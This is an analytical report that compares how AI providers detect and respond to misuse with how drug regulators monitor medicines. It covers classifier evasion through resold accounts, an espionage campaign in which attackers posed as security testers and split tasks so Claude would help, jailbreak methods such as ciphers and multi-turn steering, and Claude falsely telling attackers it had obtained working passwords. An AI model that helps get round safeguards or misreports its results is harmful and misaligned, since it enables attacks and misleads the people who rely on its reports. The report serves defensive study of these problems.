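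In the third case, a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers looked like a single account, which sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anyone counting accounts would have recorded one user with strangely varied interests, and a summary of the whole account could easily have missed an hour's work among so many messages.

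The last two cases involve the venom and toxin researchers whose work the classifier mostly let through. One asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic banned both under its rule against using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to apply than a rule about intent.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both good and harm. The figure is better evidence that scientists at these institutions routinely use Claude despite the restrictions than that they are running weapons programmes. It is also a minimum, since the search could find only activity that Anthropic had kept and could link to an institution.

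Anthropic takes the cases as evidence of persistent evasion by researchers tied to such states, but says they don't show that a biological attack is imminent. It proposes offering its most capable biology tools only to researchers whose identity and employer it has checked, and retaining enough data to investigate. For honest users, this would close two of the gaps in the table, zero data retention and resold access, but it wouldn't cover anyone who runs a downloaded model.

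### What people notice before the monitors do

Companies often learn about faults from the people affected by them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. The share for Microsoft's other cloud services was 13.7%.

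Part of the difference comes from the immaturity of the AI services and their monitors. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. A monitor that checks whether a server responds within a second won't detect a nonsensical response that a customer can recognize. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

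Almost all of these incidents were service faults. Among the ones Chen and colleagues analysed closely, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% bad output from the model. Customers report such faults because they want them fixed. A fraudster whose scam is working has no reason to report it, so the share of misuse that users report is probably much lower. The 38.3% also leaves out incidents that neither a monitor nor a person noticed, because those aren't in Microsoft's database.

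### How drug agencies monitor people who hide

Deliberate misuse of medicines, such as taking opioid painkillers to get high, is a better guide to concealed AI misuse than ordinary side effects are. Users hide it from their doctors, some sell the pills, and both users and sellers change their habits when the authorities intervene. Few of them will send a regulator a spontaneous report.

The US RADARS system collects data when misuse is difficult or pointless to hide. *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics* (Iwanicki, Severtson and colleagues, 2016) describes four of its sources. Poison centres hear from frightened people who have taken something, or from whoever is with them. Police and other investigators report cases of diversion, in which medicines leave the legal supply. Two programmes use questionnaires to ask patients entering addiction treatment, who have less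 to lose by being honest, which products they used to get high in the past 30 days.

RADARS also tracks street prices. *Crowdsourcing Black Market Prices For Prescription Opioids* compares prices submitted by the public with police prices gathered through a programme that covers about 280 agencies in 49 states. In 2015, ordinary oxycodone cost 30–35% more per milligram on the street than slow-release oxycodone. Such a gap suggests which form users prefer, and no one has to identify a user to measure it.

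Speed is another advantage. *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* points out that US poison centres can report electronically in real time, whereas national death statistics became public years later. RADARS can also follow a new product from its launch. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* used RADARS and web monitoring data to compare a new opioid with its competitors over its first three years on sale.

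Combining sources matters because each covers different people. Iwanicki and colleagues compared immediate-release opioids, which made up about 90% of US opioid prescriptions, with extended-release ones, which release a larger dose slowly. Their results for the end of 2015 are below.

| Source | Immediate-release compared with extended-release, per person in the population | Extended-release compared with immediate-release, per prescription |
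|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | 4.6 times as many cases | 2.8 times as many |
| Police and other investigators | 6.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Opioid treatment programmes | 1.6 times | 7.7 times |
| Other addiction clinics | 1.5 times | 8.9 times |

All four sources show that immediate-release pills are abused more in total, and extended-release pills more per prescription, but the size of the difference varies greatly by source. Iwanicki and colleagues suggest that experienced users, who are more common in treatment, seek out the extended-release pills. Someone relying only on poison-centre calls would underestimate this preference, while relying only on clinics would lead them to overestimate it among casual users.

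The poison centres in RADARS hear about only some cases, patients may misidentify a pill, and the police data cover a small part of diversion. Drug companies pay for RADARS through subscriptions, although a public hospital authority in Denver owns it and the subscribers had no role in this analysis.

France treats addiction and abuse as a separate branch of drug safety, called addictovigilance, with its own network of regional centres. Besides collecting case reports, the centres survey patients at addiction clinics every year, gather suspicious prescriptions from pharmacists and receive toxicologists' findings on drug-related deaths. Forged prescriptions are especially useful for early warning because they show intent and demand, often before anyone is hurt. French researchers also search health insurance claims for people who obtain overlapping prescriptions from several doctors. No doctor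 could detect this alone, but the researchers can because the claims end up in one database. Spreading work over several AI providers is similar, but the providers have no such database.

The European Union has a different system for new psychoactive substances, drugs that imitate controlled ones but may not yet be illegal. Since 1997 its early warning system has linked national monitoring centres, which pass on what forensic and hospital laboratories find in seized powders and patients' blood. When a laboratory identifies a molecule that is new to Europe, the EU's drugs agency alerts the other countries and starts collecting reports of harm. The agency now monitors more than 1,000 substances, partly because manufacturers alter a molecule slightly once governments ban it. One confirmed sample is enough for a notification, so the system needn't wait for a statistical excess. But it depends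 on laboratories looking for substances outside their standard list, just as an AI provider depends on someone reading what its classifiers didn't flag.

A provider could apply the principle behind all three systems and look in the places where misuse becomes visible. Banks hear from fraud victims, security firms examine hacked networks, and police find chat histories on seized computers. Black market prices for AI accounts are another source of evidence. If the price of a resold account rises after a wave of bans, access has probably become scarcer. If the price doesn't change, the bans may have achieved little, although a change in demand could produce either result.

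### What happened after OxyContin changed

OxyContin is an extended-release form of oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma. Many people crushed the pills to snort or inject the whole dose at once, so in 2010 Purdue replaced them with a version that was harder to crush. Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, found that abuse dropped immediately and then leveled off. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, their surveys of 10,784 patients with opioid use disorder showed that the share who had used OxyContin in the past month fell from 45.1% in 2009 to 26.0% in 2012 and then stayed there until the end of 2014.

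WashU's *Harder-to-abuse OxyContin doesn’t stop illicit use* (2015) reports that almost half of the people surveyed in 2014 had used heroin in the previous month. Some patients had got round OxyContin's new formulation or simply swallowed the pills, and many had switched to heroin. Someone who monitored only OxyContin would have seen a large and lasting improvement and missed the switch to heroin.

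Heroin use might have risen without the new pills, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010, as would be expected if the new pills pushed people towards heroin. Those states also had the largest falls in OxyContin misuse, but there was less evidence of a fall in opioid deaths overall. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked at timing. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Evans and colleagues estimate that each opioid death the new pills prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

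Other researchers are less sure. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence mixed and cites work that found the switch to heroin began before 2010. Most of the FDA advisers who reviewed the question in 2020 thought that the new pills had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses, according to The Hospitalist (2020). Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) reports that they couldn't separate the pills' effect from the effects of police action against corrupt clinics and the arrival of cheap heroin and fentanyl. The state comparison seems to measure the switch better than a national trend can, because national changes affected every state, but it is still hard to say how much of the heroin epidemic the new pills caused.

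An AI ban can have the same effect. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it links to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A provider therefore can't infer much about total misuse from a fall in its own count unless somebody also checks where the misusers might have gone. Providers could use the method from the state comparison. If one company blocks a type of fraud that had been especially common in three countries, and other companies then see it rise most in those three, the fraudsters have probably switched providers.

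The comparison with opioids may be too pessimistic. Addiction makes people accept a dangerous substitute, while a spammer may give up once spamming stops being profitable. Heroin was also deadlier than the pills it replaced, whereas a misuser who loses access to the best model often has to use a worse one, as the bird flu researcher did. That advantage will shrink as the alternatives improve. A provider also can no longer monitor anyone who moves to a downloaded model, so a ban can reduce both the harm and the provider's knowledge of it.

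### Estimating how many actors nobody has found

Epidemiologists estimate the size of hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs, by comparing two incomplete lists. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists first used it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them.

Suppose a provider's classifiers lead it to 60 actors running a certain scam. Separately, tips from banks lead to 40, and 12 actors are on both lists. The classifiers found 12 of the 40 actors in the tips, or 30%. If they found 30% of all the actors too, the total is 60/0.3, or 200. In general,

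estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The provider knows of 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 actors, so about 112 of the estimated 200, or 56%, remain unknown. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 190, with a 95% interval from roughly 120 to 270.

A bigger problem is that the lists may not be independent. If the banks sent some of their tips after the provider had warned them about particular accounts, the lists would share too many names. With an overlap of 24, the estimate falls to 100. The provider would know of 76 actors and believe it had found about three quarters of all the actors, even if the true total were still 200.

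Lists can also be linked when nobody shares information, because some actors are easier to catch by any method. Suppose there are 400 actors, 100 careless and 300 careful. The classifiers find 50 careless actors and 10 careful ones, and the tips reveal 30 careless actors and 10 careful ones, so the lists again contain 60 and 40 names. By chance, about 15 careless actors and hardly any careful ones should appear on both lists. The estimate is then about 160, less than half the true number. This kind of link is likely whenever people hide, so it is usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

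Other errors make the estimate too high. If an actor uses different names with the bank and the provider, investigators may miss that two entries are the same person. Missing half of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 400. The estimate is also too high if the two sources cover different groups, such as chat users and business customers, and so rarely record the same actors.

A third list helps to check for such links. Suppose police give the provider the names of 30 actors, of whom the classifiers had already found 15 and the banks 12. If the first two sources were independent, the classifiers should have found about six of the banks' 12, since they found half of the full 30. If they found 11 of the 12, the sources are linked and the original estimate of 200 is probably too low. With numbers this small, an overlap of seven or eight could easily be due to chance.

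Anthropic found its 35 research efforts in a single search, so it has no overlap between searches from which to estimate the total. The company could run a second search starting from a different source, such as the institutions' published papers and grant announcements, and trace those projects back to accounts. If that search found 20 efforts and 10 of them were among the 35, the estimated total would be 70. That estimate would still leave out any project that neither search could have found, including those whose researchers used only a downloaded model.

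## From a signal to a decision

A provider has to act on the cases it has found, even when it suspects it has missed just as many. If five unconnected accounts make the same odd request, the cause may be a new kind of fraud or a university assignment. Somebody has to decide which it is, how serious any misuse would be and what to do, usually before the evidence is complete. Drug regulators have split this work into steps, most with a time limit.

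### The six steps in the European Union

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) explains who takes each step and how long they have.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agency for medicines with an EU-wide licence, national regulators for the rest | A search at least every six months, more often for medicines under additional monitoring |
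| Validation | Whoever detected the signal | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | A member of the EU's safety committee, or the country that leads on the medicine | 30 days |
| Prioritisation | The safety committee | By the end of its meeting |
| Assessment | An assessor the committee appoints, using data from the manufacturer | Two months for the data and two for the assessment, with further rounds if necessary |
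| Recommendation | The safety committee | Publication within a month |

During validation, an assessor decides whether a signal is worth passing on to others. The assessor removes duplicate reports, checks whether the product information already lists the reaction, and counts the cases with plausible timing and no other likely cause. Confirming a signal means only that the committee should investigate further, not that the signal is proven. A signal is "refuted" when assessors can't establish a cause at that point, which doesn't mean the drug is safe.

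To set priorities, the committee considers how severe and reversible the harm is and how many patients take the drug. It also asks what would happen to patients who stopped taking it and whether they have an alternative. A provider thinking of restricting a feature should ask the same about its legitimate users.

If confirmation and one round of assessment take the full time allowed, a recommendation comes about five months after validation, not counting the wait for meetings. For faster action, the guideline lets regulators alert each other between meetings and restrict a medicine before the assessment is complete, and it gives a manufacturer three working days to report an urgent danger.

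AI providers could copy drug regulators' second review more easily than their timetable. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence, the European Medicines Agency validates a signal and someone else confirms it. An investigator who has spent a week on a suspicious cluster wants it to be real, so a colleague who didn't find it should decide whether it goes further.

### Did the drug cause it?

To judge whether a drug caused a single patient's illness, assessors often use the Naranjo score, which Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. It adds up the answers to ten questions, each worth −1 to +2 points. For example, a patient develops liver failure three weeks after starting a painkiller. The illness came after the drug (+2), improved when the patient stopped taking it (+1), has no other likely cause (+2) and shows up in blood tests (+1). The total is 6, and a score from 5 to 8 makes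 the drug a "probable" cause. If the patient was a heavy drinker, the +2 for no other cause becomes −1, and the total drops to 3, which makes the drug only a "possible" cause.

A drug needs at least 9 points to be rated a "definite" cause, which is hard to reach unless the patient takes it again and falls ill again (+2). Earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction add only one point, so a new reaction can still score well. But an unanswered question scores zero, so a badly documented case gets a low score even if the drug caused the reaction.

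The WHO programme's centre in Uppsala uses categories instead of points: certain, probable, possible and unlikely, plus one for reports that await more information and one for reports that nobody can assess. The main difference between "probable" and "possible" is whether another disease or drug could reasonably explain the event, so the heavy drinker's case would again be "possible".

To judge a whole body of evidence, epidemiologists use nine considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order in time, whether more exposure brings more harm, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence and analogy with similar causes. The 1999 evidence that the RotaShield vaccine caused bowel obstructions in infants showed a strong and consistent association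 with the right timing, and a live virus that multiplies in the gut could plausibly disturb it. The association was not very specific, since infants also get bowel obstructions without the vaccine. Hill meant the list as an aid to judgement and didn't set a pass mark. Only the order in time is necessary, because a cause can't come after its effect.

### What the model added

A provider first has to establish whether the activity is real. A user who describes a plan to rob a bank may be writing a novel, and a model's own report of success may be wrong. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained passwords that did not work. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a victim's server logs, is therefore much more useful than additional transcript.

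The next problem is working out who is behind the misuse. Anthropic links one operation against Ukrainian and European governments to Russian state espionage because of an operator's language, the group's methods and targets, and a match with public reporting. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable clue, because AI lets lone criminals run campaigns that once required a team. A provider can often act without knowing who is responsible, since an account that attacks hospitals should lose access whoever owns it. Attribution matters more when the provider has to decide whom to warn.

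The hardest question is how much the model added over other tools. Anthropic calls this uplift, the additional harm an actor caused by using AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. In one attack, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Measuring uplift there requires an estimate of how long the same people would have taken without Claude. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, an existing scanning tool, so some of the scale didn't depend on a language model.

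It is hard to tell how much AI helped an attacker because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without it. A trial can estimate the average effect. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a task with the model, and 20 of another 100 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is 10 percentage points. If the model never made anyone do worse, 10 of the 30 successes with the model depended on it. But a trial can't show which 10, and volunteers may behave differently from criminals.

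In a particular case, a provider could replay the misuser's requests on an older model and on a free downloadable one, and ask experts to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the free model does as well, the provider's model probably added little except convenience. This test doesn't measure the effect of the model's speed or its ability to work unattended. A ban also offers a crude check, like stopping a drug to see whether a symptom goes away. If a misuser's phishing emails become less convincing or stop when the accounts close, the model was probably helping, although the misuser may just have become more careful.

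Most published judgements of uplift come from the company that made the model. A low estimate makes its product look harmless and a high one makes it look powerful, so it isn't obvious whether the bias is upward or downward. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they are a poor guide to how much AI helps the average criminal.

### Choosing an action

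The two kinds of organisation have similar options, with one large exception.

| Drug regulator | Nearest equivalent for a provider | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Warn doctors and patients | Warn likely victims, banks or other providers | Small |
| Require a new study | Keep watching and collect more cases | None, but any harm continues |
| Restrict the drug to certain patients | Limit a feature for some users, or offer it only to verified ones | Some lose access or have to prove who they are |
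| Withdraw the drug | Switch off the feature or model | Everyone loses it |
| No close equivalent | Ban an account | Severe if the ban is a mistake, but limited to one customer |
| No close equivalent | Add or retrain a classifier | Some harmless requests fail |

Unlike a drug regulator, an AI provider can act against the person responsible for misuse. If 1% of patients crush and inject a painkiller, a regulator has to weigh the harm to them against the relief of the other 99%. A provider that finds 1% of its users misusing a model can ban them and leave everyone else alone. Bans are therefore the natural first choice. Their main weakness is that banned users come back, so a provider that relies only on bans may have to find the same misuse repeatedly.

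Restrictions suit harms that a provider can't trace to identifiable bad actors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new rules under which ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so historians and journalists will also get less information. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. This resembles a warning not to give a drug to children, except that a pharmacist usually knows the patient's age and OpenAI has to guess it.

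Verifying users resembles requiring a prescription, because access depends on who the user is as well as what they ask. It makes more sense for limiting help with virology than for preventing spam, but it also shuts out capable people who have no employer to vouch for them.

### Building a defence from a few examples

When investigators confirm a new jailbreak, they may have only one or two examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is enough to block the whole method. It gave each of five defences one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak, such as writing a request in cipher or steering a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per method to imitate the example with different harmful requests. The best defence retrained the classifier that screens prompts, using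 the imitations and harmless queries.

Attacks of the same kind then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, 93.6% less often. Without the imitations, an average of 12% of all these attacks still worked, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well against the original attacks but much worse against altered ones, so they are a poor choice against people who adapt.

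Retraining the classifier barely increased the number of harmless queries it refused. But Peng and colleagues took the training and test queries from the same collection, so it might do worse on other traffic. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the main difficulty with emerging misuse. And they point out that rapid response is inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. It works better against fraud that takes weeks of conversation.

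Later work addressed some practical difficulties. A classifier that keeps learning new attacks may forget old ones, but the system in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) still scored 85% on familiar prompts after its last update, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), by Ming, Chen and colleagues, describes a system in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, where some of them work. It adapts a classifier to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

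Sangfor also trains its classifier on harmless counterparts to harmful requests. For example, it pairs requests for help with gambling with requests for material that discourages gambling, so that the classifier learns to distinguish requests by purpose and not just by topic. Providers should probably do this for every new kind of misuse, because a classifier trained only on the harmful requests will tend to block all requests on the subject.

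The system can also look for harms that nobody has named. It measures how far each conversation is from its training data, clusters the most unusual ones and sends a cluster to staff once it has 30 members. Building a defence also starts with at least 30 examples. Both thresholds are low for a commercial service, but six blackmailers with one conversation each would still go unnoticed.

### Ten days in September 2025

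According to Anthropic's announcement, the company detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the operation's size, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It published the announcement on 13 November. The attackers had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

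The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked routine and gave Claude little information about the wider purpose.

Banning accounts during the investigation limited the damage, but the attackers could tell from each ban that someone had noticed them. Waiting would have let Anthropic learn more about the operation, but more victims would have lost data. Acting early seems right in this case because break-ins were already under way. For a slow scam with no known victims yet, it might be better to watch for a few days before banning accounts.

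Ten days is quick compared with five months for a drug signal, partly because one company held the evidence and could act on it without asking anyone. But the announcement gives the date of detection, not the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell how early the warning came. The method also remained in use after the campaign was stopped, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found it among every class of attacker it investigated.

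### When to tell the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became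 public.

What happened inside the company is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

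British Columbia's government has also sued, claiming that a single phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before it. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the chats made public. The chats should make it easier to judge how much evidence the reviewers had.

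OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

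The revised criteria still refer to "imminent" violence, but in June 2025 this attack was eight months away. A reviewer who had read the user's intentions correctly might still have concluded that no attack was imminent. A threshold based on the threat's credibility and severity would fit such cases better, with imminence used only to decide how fast to call.

However, a looser threshold also reports more harmless people to the police. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and five of the owners will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 accounts, including one of the five, while a looser rule refers 500, including three. The looser rule reports two more future attackers, along with 448 more people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those people will be in distress, and a visit from armed officers can itself lead to harm. Many others may stop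 telling a chatbot, or anyone, about violent thoughts.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The figure would be much more informative alongside the number of accounts reviewed and the number of referrals that police considered useful. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

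Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. In the European drug system, a manufacturer can argue that a signal is false, but an outside body makes the final decision. No comparable body reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account before the attack.

### A weak signal from first flag to decision

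This invented case applies the European steps to a provider. An AI reviewer is sorting a random sample of conversations that no classifier has flagged. It puts one under "other" because the user wanted 40 letters telling tenants that their landlord had a new bank account.

| Day and step | Evidence required | What the team finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | One case that ordinary use doesn't easily explain | The letters are in the names of 12 different landlords | Open a file and leave the account alone |
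| 3. Validation | No existing category fits, and the harm would be real if the suspicion is right | The account's history shows no sign of a letting agency | Write a case definition and search 30 days of logs |
| 5. Confirmation | Unconnected actors beyond the first, judged by an analyst who didn't find the signal | Three more actors, where older logs suggest 0.5 a month | Start an investigation |
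| 6. Prioritisation | An estimate of the harm and of the cost of acting | Each victim could lose a month's rent, while a block delays some letters | Temporarily block such letters from all four actors |
| 6–12. Assessment | Evidence from outside the conversations, and a test of uplift | A bank confirms fraud by the first actor, and a free model writes equally good letters | Ban the first actor and restore any account the team clears |
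| 14. Recommendation | A remedy that works on new examples without blocking real landlords | A retrained classifier catches most test letters and few genuine ones | Deploy the classifier, warn other banks and review after 30 days |

On day 5, the team leaves the first actor out of the count because that case suggested the definition. Three or more others would appear by chance about once in 70 months, which is rare enough to justify an investigation but not a ban.

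The assessment then removes most of this evidence. One of the three is the first actor using a different payment card. Another manages property for several landlords and really has changed banks, so the team lifts the block and apologises. That leaves one unexplained actor where 0.5 were expected, which is unremarkable. The team keeps that account under observation. The bank's confirmation is the only basis for the ban. If the bank had found nothing, the team should have lifted the remaining blocks, kept the case definition and run the search again a month later.

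## Reporting duties and shared databases

The team that found the landlord letters warned other banks by choice. A drug company that learns of a serious reaction to its medicine usually has 15 days to tell a regulator, even if it doubts the medicine caused it. AI companies now have reporting duties in the European Union and California, and New York's begin in January 2027. None of these laws would have required the team to report the letters.

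### What a drug company has to report

A US manufacturer must send the FDA a report within 15 calendar days if a reaction is both serious and unexpected. A serious reaction kills or disables a patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or causes a birth defect. An unexpected one is missing from the drug's label, or worse than the label describes. The short deadline therefore applies to the cases most likely to reveal something new. If the label already warns of liver failure, for example, another case can wait for the company's next periodic report, which is due every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

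An identifiable patient, someone who reported the case, a suspected drug and a reaction are enough to require a drug company to file a report. Filing it doesn't count as admitting that the drug caused the reaction. US rules also cover overdoses and drug abuse, so if someone dies after crushing and injecting a painkiller, the manufacturer must report the death even though the patient ignored the instructions.

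In the European Union, companies must report any serious suspected reaction within 15 days, whether or not it was expected, and other suspected reactions in EU patients within 90 days. Each company must also name a qualified person, living in the EU, who is responsible for its safety monitoring, so that inspectors know who must explain a late report.

European companies also submit periodic benefit-risk reports, usually every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, then yearly for two years, then every three years. In each report, companies estimate how many patients have taken the drug, list the signals they have examined, including those they rejected, and judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. These reports provide some of the exposure data that spontaneous reports lack.

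Regulators check compliance through inspections. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had not assessed about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme, including about 15,000 reports of deaths. Nobody knew yet whether Roche's medicines had contributed to any of the deaths. The EU can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for such failures if the medicine has an EU-wide licence, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval.

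The public can see much of the resulting data. According to the FDA, its new Adverse Event Monitoring System publishes reports in real time, while the older databases published them quarterly. The system now includes reports on drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and the agency planned to add medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system doesn't change what companies must submit.

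### The AI rules beside the drug rules

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires an AI system to have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

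- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: two days for disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

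Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which introduced draft guidance on this duty, gave August 2026 as the expected start date. A few days before that date, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for most high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Article 73 will therefore have little to apply to before December 2027. The amendments also give the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it will receive the reports on those systems.

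California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended this year to match it more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both require them to report a "critical safety incident". The amended bill published by the New York State Senate defines this as any of the following:

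- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

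A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing something on a short list, which includes giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
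|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Manufacturer | Serious and unexpected reaction | 15 days | FDA | Individual reports without patients' names |
| EU drug law | Manufacturer | Any suspected reaction | 15 days if serious, otherwise 90 | EudraVigilance | Summary data |
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | No undue delay, or 2–15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish reports |
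| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2–15 days | National authorities or the AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 |

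If an incident puts lives at immediate risk, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute text published by Counsel Stack, and New York will let them report to its own office. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

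### Six accounts and no proven victim

Suppose six accounts are using a model for a new kind of fraud, such as the landlord letters, and no victim has come forward.

Under the AI Act, the provider has nothing to report, because a serious incident requires harm that has already happened. If a tenant is later found to have lost a month's rent, the model indirectly contributed, but the loss may not count as "serious harm to property". Article 73 wouldn't apply even after it takes effect, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system.

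The case isn't reportable in California or New York either. New York's list of crimes explicitly includes theft by false pretence, so fraud could qualify. But the losses would have to reach $1 billion in a single incident, which would take about 670,000 victims at $1,500 each. Even a fraud that large might not count if people chose the targets and sent the letters, because the model would have been acting under human oversight.

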